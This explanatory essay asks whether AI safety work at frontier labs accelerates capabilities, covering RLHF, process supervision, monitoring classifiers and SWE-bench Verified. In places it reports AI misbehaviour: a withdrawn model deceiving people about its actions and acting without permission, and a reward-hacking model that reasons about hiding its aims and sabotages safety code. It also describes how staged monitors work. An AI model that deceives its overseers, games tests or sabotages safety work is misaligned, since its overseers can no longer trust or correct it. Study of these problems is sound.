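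Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August, it had resumed most reinforcement learning. Some environments still had to wait for a person to check them, and others for an updated classifier. Training in the second group could resume only when safety engineers finished the update.

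Safety work that lets a company resume using a model can also improve the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew staff access to a model for very long tasks, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that can interrupt the model's work. OpenAI also found that the model followed its instructions less well as tasks went on. Training it to retain them kept it aligned for longer and presumably also made it more useful.

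OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks that other safety-critical industries rely on. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

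The guidelines set out who can stop a run. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. In late September, OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

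Under rules like these, a good safety tool can speed up training without lowering the standard. A monitor that raises many false alarms will probably stop some safe runs. An engineer who makes the monitor more accurate prevents those stops, but the monitor might also catch more real problems, which would stop more runs.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow down releases but give the company more confidence to "safely move forward". It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI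 hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal business one, because the model would not have served users well. In a case like this, fixing an alignment problem is also part of getting a product ready for release.

However, the security work could make teams share less. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment, and Anthropic also retired some shared internal services. If the alignment team's sampling service has to run in a separate cluster, other teams can't simply start sending requests to it. They can still copy the code, but fewer may bother because that takes more effort.

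### Moving engineers to safety work

In April 2026, Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, the opposite of the common worry that a lab will lend its safety engineers to product teams. Some researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

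More moves followed in the autumn. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees by the end of November, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says the company did so to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

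Moving capabilities staff to safety work slows capabilities work while they are away, but it may also create new ways for tools to spread. An engineer who has spent years on pretraining knows what its researchers need and how their code works, so her former colleagues may find her safety software unusually easy to adopt. Staff who go back, as most teams did in the summer, also take what they have learned with them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes many of the company's safety goals as needing large efforts across departments, so this kind of contact is likely to continue.

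The delay is hard to check from outside. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its protections are good enough. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Smaller experiments continued during the six weeks without pretraining. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, so the company lost less than six weeks of progress.

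Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in which category. Shared infrastructure makes that particularly hard to decide. Suppose the alignment engineer spends those two weeks using the new model to make her sampling service faster for safety research. The rule appears to allow this, but if the capabilities teams already use her service, their experiments speed up as well.

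### The computing cost of safeguards

Safeguards use chips that a company could otherwise use to train or run models. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitored, though the figure varied a good deal between jobs. At that rate, a cluster that can do 120 units of computation would do 100 units of research and 20 of monitoring. If a safety engineer halved the computation needed for monitoring, the same cluster could do about 109 units of research, or 9% more, even if no other team adopted a tool or changed how it works.

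The company could also use the saved computation to monitor more jobs. Checking half of all jobs with 20% overhead takes as much computation as checking all of them with 10%. OpenAI has been monitoring more of its work. Before the summer it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain level used tools, and for any use of its Astra model with tools.

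OpenAI limits the computation needed for checking by doing it in stages. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computation. As an illustration, suppose a full investigation took as much computation as the job itself. Investigating everything would double the total, but a classifier that used 1% as much computation as the job and passed on 5% of the work would bring the added computation down to about 6%. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a later study on how to train efficient classifiers of this type.

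Classifiers also affect which models customers can use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the company's first models with classifiers against biological weapons to May 2025, but reports that the contractor chats ran without them, in a gap that lasted until April 2026. By August 2026, Anthropic's generally available models also had classifiers that blocked prohibited cyber activity, while selected partners could use Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers.

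According to TechTrenches, Anthropic was holding back some newer models from general release in late 2026 until its misuse classifiers improved. An engineer who improves those classifiers can bring the release forward, but doesn't necessarily speed up development of the next model, since Anthropic's researchers may already be using the unreleased ones.

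## Training methods that moved from safety teams to products

Most of the systems in those adverts and pause announcements are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects. RLHF, which trains models on people's judgements, has a longer record. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI, which later used it to train ChatGPT. He has given a numerical estimate of how much his work sped up AI.

### Learning from people's choices

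Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer could reward a measurement of the result, but the robot might then earn a high score without making anything a person would want to eat. The paper links this difficulty to the fear that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from ours.

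Its method replaces the hand-written score with people's choices. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, of an agent practising a task, such as controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every clip a score. The agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and people compare new clips as its behaviour changes.

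If the reward model gives clip A a score of r_A and clip B a score of r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance of being chosen, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Chess ratings work similarly. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

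The reward model can then score any number of clips that nobody has watched, so the method needs little human time. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, and none of their experiments that used human feedback needed more than about five hours. But people had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because otherwise the agent could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

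Christiano wanted to try the method on language next. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a mid-2017 prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. The team that formed under Geoffrey Irving in 2018 finished its first language project in 2019, and after a follow-up project the method seemed ready for production.

### InstructGPT and the work behind it

InstructGPT was the version that reached customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of answering it. When the team asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

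The team hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, with each ranking of nine answers providing 36 comparisons. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers. A penalty kept the answers close to those GPT-3 had given before this step, because a model that drifts too far tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

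Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The final step of training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point a better investment than training larger models.

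Much of InstructGPT's ability was already in GPT-3, and the new training made it easier to use. InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, even after the team changed the training to limit the decline. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt with each request. Customers will pay for ease of use, so InstructGPT probably did more to speed up AI through sales and investment than by teaching researchers how to build stronger models.

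Anyone could read how the method worked, including the equations, but repeating it took a lot of practical work. OpenAI had to screen contractors, write instructions for them, answer their questions in a shared chat room and collect prompts from customers who were trying early versions. The engineers also found that training could become unstable when the reward model had 175 billion parameters, so they used one with 6 billion. A rival can learn a lesson like that from a paper, but it still has to hire the contractors and write the software.

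The acknowledgements list some of the people who contributed to that software, described as "the infrastructure used to train and deploy our models". They include Daniel Ziegler, lead author of the 2019 language project, and OpenAI's entire supercomputing team. So the alignment project relied on people who served the whole company, and at least one engineer from the earlier safety work helped build the systems behind a product. The list does not show whether other teams reused any of the alignment team's own code.

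OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, this time on conversations, and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

### Christiano's estimate and his critics

Christiano published his defence of RLHF on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. In a footnote, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, though he calls both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

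Christiano thinks safety teams' work on human feedback sped up progress only a little, because companies had other ways to get a similar product, such as training a model to imitate good answers, which he thinks works nearly as well. He also expects that somebody would have taken up human feedback anyway by the time it mattered commercially. More generally, he argues that safety researchers are a small share of the people in AI, are not trying to speed things up, and work in a field where each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Their accidental contribution to progress should therefore be small, unless the details of a particular case show otherwise. This argument is weaker for infrastructure, because the number of safety researchers doesn't reflect the effect of an engineer whose one service speeds up hundreds of colleagues.

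Christiano believes safety research gained a lot in return. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the harder problems that arise once such training works, such as how people can judge answers they don't understand. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF. Christiano concedes that most of this follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3. He had underestimated the model size it needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something else.

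Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of that, because he saw almost no other difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, that OpenAI had made it easy for ordinary people to talk to, and that the public had not realised how good language models already were. He thought the release would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained the model only on examples of good conversations.

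Two of OpenAI's models seem to offer a test of this. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, but commenters pointed out that the two models may also have learned from different data. And because text-davinci-002 had already benefited from human ratings, the comparison can't show how a company with no feedback pipeline would have fared.

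Average answer quality may be the wrong measure of RLHF's value to products. One commenter guessed that RLHF does less to produce good answers than to prevent bad ones, and a company may not dare to release a chatbot that sometimes insults its users. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took Sydney as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney would be strong evidence for Habryka's view if Microsoft had not used RLHF, but nobody in the discussion could confirm that.

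Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they estimated the effect in weeks. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI than most AI spending does, and because he feared the AI race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his numbers RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

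That is at least ten times Christiano's estimate of his own effect, but Christiano was judging one person's contribution over four years, while Habryka was judging a method that several teams had worked on and the most successful product that came out of it. Even if Habryka is right, a single engineer on one of those teams would account for only part of those weeks.

Christiano thinks the strongest criticism of this period is that people who cared about safety helped train language models at all, which has little to do with RLHF. His team's early infrastructure for language models is an example of that help.

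### How soon others would have done it

The idea behind RLHF would probably have emerged soon even without Christiano and colleagues. They cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and they write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Akrour and others. Their contribution was making that approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

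The working pipeline is harder to judge. Any lab could have copied the method after 2017, but Habryka points out that before ChatGPT the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. (DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback by September 2022, but Irving had moved there and worked on it.) Christiano says this was because RLHF did not yet matter much commercially. He believes that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have found RLHF or something equally good without help. Habryka was unconvinced by this example because Schulman also cared about safety. He would have found an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano more convincing.

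Both explanations are consistent with five years passing without an independent copy. The lead in capabilities was shorter than that, because for most of those years the models were too weak for a chatbot to attract many customers. It should be measured from when RLHF became commercially valuable to when a rival would have had it working. With the papers already public, a capable team might have needed several months, mostly to organise the labelling and get the training stable.

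Alignment researchers could use RLHF from 2017, several years before it was worth much to product teams. This head start helps answer a commenter who argued that the safety team's work made no difference if others would have developed the method anyway. Christiano replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to do things sooner and in a different way. Safety researchers may not have got full value from those early years, given how badly the follow-up work on small models went.

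### Rewarding each step of a solution

Another OpenAI method was much more closely connected to raw ability. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision trains the model only on whether a solution's final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. Unlike process supervision, outcome supervision treats a solution as correct when it contains two errors that cancel out.

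Software can check a final answer, but people had to check the reasoning steps. Labellers marked 800,000 steps as correct, wrong or ambiguous, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model built on GPT-4 generated all the solutions. Labelling random solutions would have wasted much of the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, so OpenAI mostly chose wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. These were sure to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data was selected this way. Smaller experiments suggested that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

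To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and had each model choose one. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. It did better than an outcome-supervised model and a majority vote among the solutions, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 73%, against 64% for outcome supervision and 61% for the vote. The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, which made the comparison somewhat unfair, but process supervision also did better in smaller experiments where both kinds of model were trained on the same ones.

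The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions did not improve, and the whole gain came from generating many solutions and choosing well among them. That takes a great deal of inference, so a faster sampling service would have helped directly.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presented process supervision as alignment work. The method rewards a model for reasoning that people have approved, and people can inspect such reasoning more easily. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, and this reduction, known as an alignment tax, discourages companies from using them. OpenAI reported that process supervision instead improved performance, a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped that this would encourage others to adopt the method.

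A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the experiments measured only capabilities and that the link to safety was an analogy. The objection seems fair, because the experiments did not test whether process supervision makes a model more honest or less likely to do harm. They showed that the reward model became better at picking correct solutions. This gain in mathematics was the main result, so it would be odd to call it a spillover.

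The public evidence on whether this work led to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, is mostly about the people involved. The page for a talk, OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), describes Lightman as a researcher on reasoning and reliability who had earlier built data infrastructure for Nuro, a self-driving car company. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, the credits listed Lightman, Kosaraju and their co-author Karl Cobbe among the foundational contributors. Their experience presumably carried over to o1, but OpenAI has not said whether it trained the model with labels on individual steps.

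The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried process-supervised reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and had dropped them. It found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model learned to exploit the reward model. For its reasoning training, DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers, the approach that had performed worse in OpenAI's comparison.

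OpenAI also published all 800,000 labels, which any lab could use. But other projects soon began producing step labels without human annotators. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces these projects, starting with Math-Shepherd later in 2023, which judges a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself gets labels from Lean, software that checks formal proofs. So the slow, expensive human labelling effort may have put the field only months ahead of where cheaper methods would have taken it.

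### Reward hacking and better training tasks

DeepSeek's trouble with its reward model was a form of reward hacking, which can also happen when answers are checked automatically. In a typical coding task, software runs a set of tests on the model's program and gives a reward if they pass. The model may learn to make the test program stop early and report success without solving the task.

In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. The researchers taught a pretrained model about several hacks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to these hacks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it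 began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers. When it worked on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

Ordinary RLHF only partly fixed the misbehaviour. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations that resembled its safety training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacks. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This one-line change to its instructions reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though it still hacked the tasks more than 99% of the time. The researchers call this inoculation prompting, and they think it works because a model with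 permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with being malicious.

The researchers had picked vulnerable tasks and told the model about the hacks in advance, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a normal training run. But the main finding has held up so far, since Anthropic's 2026 experiment with faulty environments produced similar kinds of misbehaviour.

Repairing a training environment removes the cause of the cheating and can also make the model more useful. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts lists, and the tests always use the same three lists. A model can get full marks by storing the three sorted lists and printing them. If an engineer on a safety team changes the tests to generate new lists every time, the model has to write a program that really sorts. It then practices programming instead of cheating. This also benefits customers,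 since most of them want code that works in use as well as in tests.

The repaired task goes straight into the training of the company's main model, so other teams don't have to adopt anything, whereas a sampling service's effect is limited by how widely it is adopted. If a tenth of all environments taught a model nothing except how to cheat, repairing them would give about 11% more useful training from the same chips. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model can learn something from a faulty task.

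A capabilities team would repair many of these tasks without help, because it has good reason to fix a hack that customers complain about or that ruins a training run. But subtle hacks raise the score the team uses to judge its progress, so nobody has much reason to investigate. These are probably the hacks that a safety engineer would fix longest before the capabilities team did. They are also the most likely to stay in training long enough to affect how the model behaves elsewhere, so an engineer who looks for them will probably do more for both safety and capabilities than one who fixes the obvious ones.

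Inoculation prompting comes closer to helping only safety. With it, the model in the sorting example would still print its three stored lists and learn nothing about sorting, but it would be less likely to turn to sabotage. An engineer who wanted to avoid speeding up capabilities might therefore prefer it. Anthropic would still want the task repaired, as its freeze on environment changes in April 2026 showed.

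## Tests and inspection tools taken up outside safety teams

Tests can spread beyond a safety team more easily than training software can, because a test is often a set of files that anyone can download. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI released in August 2024. Rival labs soon used it to advertise their models.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm. In 2024 the risks it covered included model autonomy, and the ability to finish software tasks without help was a key part of the "medium" level. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI's Frontier Evals team explained in a Latent Space interview, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, that coding is only one part of AI research, but a model that could automate research would have to be good at it. A team watching for such a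 model needs a test that doesn't underestimate what models can do.

Researchers at Princeton published the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the project's code, and must change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model is not shown. The first set failed before the project's own developers made their change and passed afterwards. The second checks that the rest of the program still works.

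Some of the tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the function issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the checks were to reject a good solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3 on either question, OpenAI discarded the task. It discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and took the final 500 from the rest. An experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

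With the best agent software OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The original set therefore understated what GPT-4o could do, which is the mistake a Preparedness team most wants to avoid. OpenAI and the Princeton researchers also released software that runs each task in its own container, an isolated environment with the right version of every program. These changes made the test easier for any lab to run and its results more trustworthy.

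### From risk test to headline score

*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that labs "love to list in their model releases". Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president who helped create the Verified version, attributed its popularity to convenience. A computer can score solutions quickly without anyone reading them, and the result is a single number that companies can compare.

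The top score then began to level off, rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, passing required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the description didn't always mention. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that nobody had asked for.

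OpenAI picked tasks that models failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362. Even if none of those were flawed, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the share at between 5% and 10%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, less than three percentage points above the record. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

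Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a parameter that the task description left out, and the model's written reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could recite the official solution or specific wording for some tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

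OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

### Whether the test sped up progress

Researchers have studied how closely scores on safety tests correlate with general capability, but SWE-bench Verified measures a general capability directly. It is hard to determine whether having the benchmark helped labs improve faster.

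Glaese thinks that tests like this give people something to improve their models on, and that OpenAI and the industry learned a lot from this one. At the time of the interview she ran OpenAI's alignment team, its human data team and the team behind Codex, its coding agent. The human data team had built the test with Frontier Evals, so the results could easily reach people working on a coding product. OpenAI also warns that flawed tests can affect research priorities, which implies that scores influence what its researchers work on.

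A better test helps a lab choose between training methods. Suppose two methods produce models that solve 40% and 44% of fair tasks. If half of the tasks in the original test were impossible, the models would score 20% and 22% on it, and the lab would need about 2.7 times as many tasks to tell them apart with the same confidence. A cleaned test avoids that extra work, but the original had 2,294 tasks, so a lab could have run more of them. OpenAI's cleaning mostly saved time on testing, which is probably a small part of the research cycle.

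Labs can also use the format for training. A bug report with hidden checks is already a reinforcement learning environment, and open-source projects contain huge numbers of such reports. Academic researchers released a training set of this kind, SWE-Gym, in December 2024. But the format came from Princeton, so OpenAI's work on the 500 test tasks deserves little credit or blame for this use.

One way to investigate is to compare score gains on SWE-bench Verified with gains on coding tests that labs did not advertise. If scores rose equally fast on both, SWE-bench Verified may only have measured progress. If they rose faster on SWE-bench Verified, labs were probably training for the test or had leaked answers in their data. Neither result would settle whether the test helped labs make models better at coding in general, because that would have raised scores on the other tests too. Settling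 that would require a lab's records of which training decisions depended on a SWE-bench Verified score and what the team would have done with the older version. No lab appears to have published such records.

OpenAI's cleaned version of SWE-bench probably mainly measured progress and sped it up slightly. SWE-bench was already popular before the cleaning, and coding tools were valuable enough that labs would have competed over them anyway. Somebody else would probably have fixed the worst tasks within months. Any gain went to every lab, because OpenAI published the tasks.

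OpenAI's Preparedness work also produced two tests that come closer to AI research itself. MLE-bench, from October 2024, uses 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The best agent at the time earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether a model can reproduce 20 recent research papers from scratch. The best model at the time scored 21%. Labs have long since replaced the models behind both results.

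A capabilities team would learn more from MLE-bench or PaperBench than from a test made up of short bug fixes. But a single MLE-bench attempt can take a day of computing, and PaperBench needs a detailed marking scheme for every paper, so they are less convenient for checking each new version of a model. Watkins thinks OpenAI would probably not release tests based on its own research code. Withholding them would keep them from competitors, but capabilities teams at OpenAI could still use them.

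### Inspect and other testing software

The software that runs a test can spread even when the test itself stays private. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. In a quiz, the solver passes each question to the model and the scorer compares its answer with the correct one. In a coding task, the solver can give the model a command line inside a sandbox and let it work until it finishes, and then the scorer runs hidden checks. Inspect logs every message and command, so a researcher can later see why the model failed. The researcher can test another company's model by changing one setting.

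The institute uses Inspect for its own work, and other organizations have also adopted it, in each case for something other than capabilities work. METR switched to Inspect in January 2026 for measuring how long a task AI models can complete, Epoch AI runs benchmarks with it, and Google DeepMind has released some of its dangerous-capability tests in Inspect's format.

Capabilities teams can use Inspect too, and its accompanying collection of ready-made tests includes general ones in mathematics, science and coding. But there seems to be no public account of a frontier lab using it to decide how to train a model. Large labs have little need for it because they have their own evaluation platforms, such as the one at Anthropic that tracks training runs. Inspect probably saves more work for universities and small companies, which would otherwise have to build something similar or use another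 open-source tool.

One of those tools is Harbor, which runs AI agents in containers and which its developers also offer for reinforcement learning. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, used it to test models on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how staff found a few faults in Harbor during large runs and contributed the fixes to the project. A lab that trains coding agents with Harbor gets those fixes too. Small fixes like these probably arrive only a little sooner than they otherwise would, since the next team to attempt a large run would probably run into the same faults.

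### Christiano's case for sharing test results

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued in detail for publishing this kind of work. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, which was testing GPT-4 and Claude and had to decide how much to reveal. He wanted the group to share tasks, testing software and results, and was willing to include small improvements to agents where these were hard to separate from the results.

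Christiano's main reason was that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak may not protect it well against theft, or may wrongly assume it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano believed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

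He had several reasons for thinking the harm was small. People who build language models know from daily use what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The most enthusiastic developers were already running short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would not get them much further. Good ideas also tend to occur to many people at once. For example, people independently came up with chain-of-thought reasoning several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

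Another reason had to do with agents, programs that let a language model plan, use tools and act in steps. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models and far less on agents, so easy improvements were waiting for whoever invested first. As in his defence of RLHF, Christiano argued that early progress leaves less to gain later, when time is worth more to safety research. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later on, and that a later day is worth about twice as much. If r is the number of days that come back later and v is how much more each is worth, the effect on safety, measured in present-day days, is

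r × v − 1

With Christiano's guesses, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 1, or zero. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for r, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Nobody has measured r or v, so the formula mainly shows why he was undecided about speeding up agents but confident about sharing test results.

Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Oliver Habryka thought sharing was good overall but rejected the idea that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano liked agents because they broke a task into steps that people could read and check. Habryka expected companies to train them by reinforcement learning on whole tasks instead, which would make their thinking harder to follow. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. Habryka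 has turned out to be closer to the truth on this, as labs now train agents on large collections of reinforcement learning environments. But today's models still write out much of their reasoning, and labs monitor it.

Another commenter thought the decision should depend mainly on what other people would do anyway. In 2023 somebody had built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. The commenter thought it was clearly good to test such an agent in a controlled setting shortly before the public could build one, but not clearly good to build a better version than anyone would otherwise have tried. This is the same idea as the counterfactual lead, and it favours testing abilities that models already have over developing new techniques for getting more out of them.

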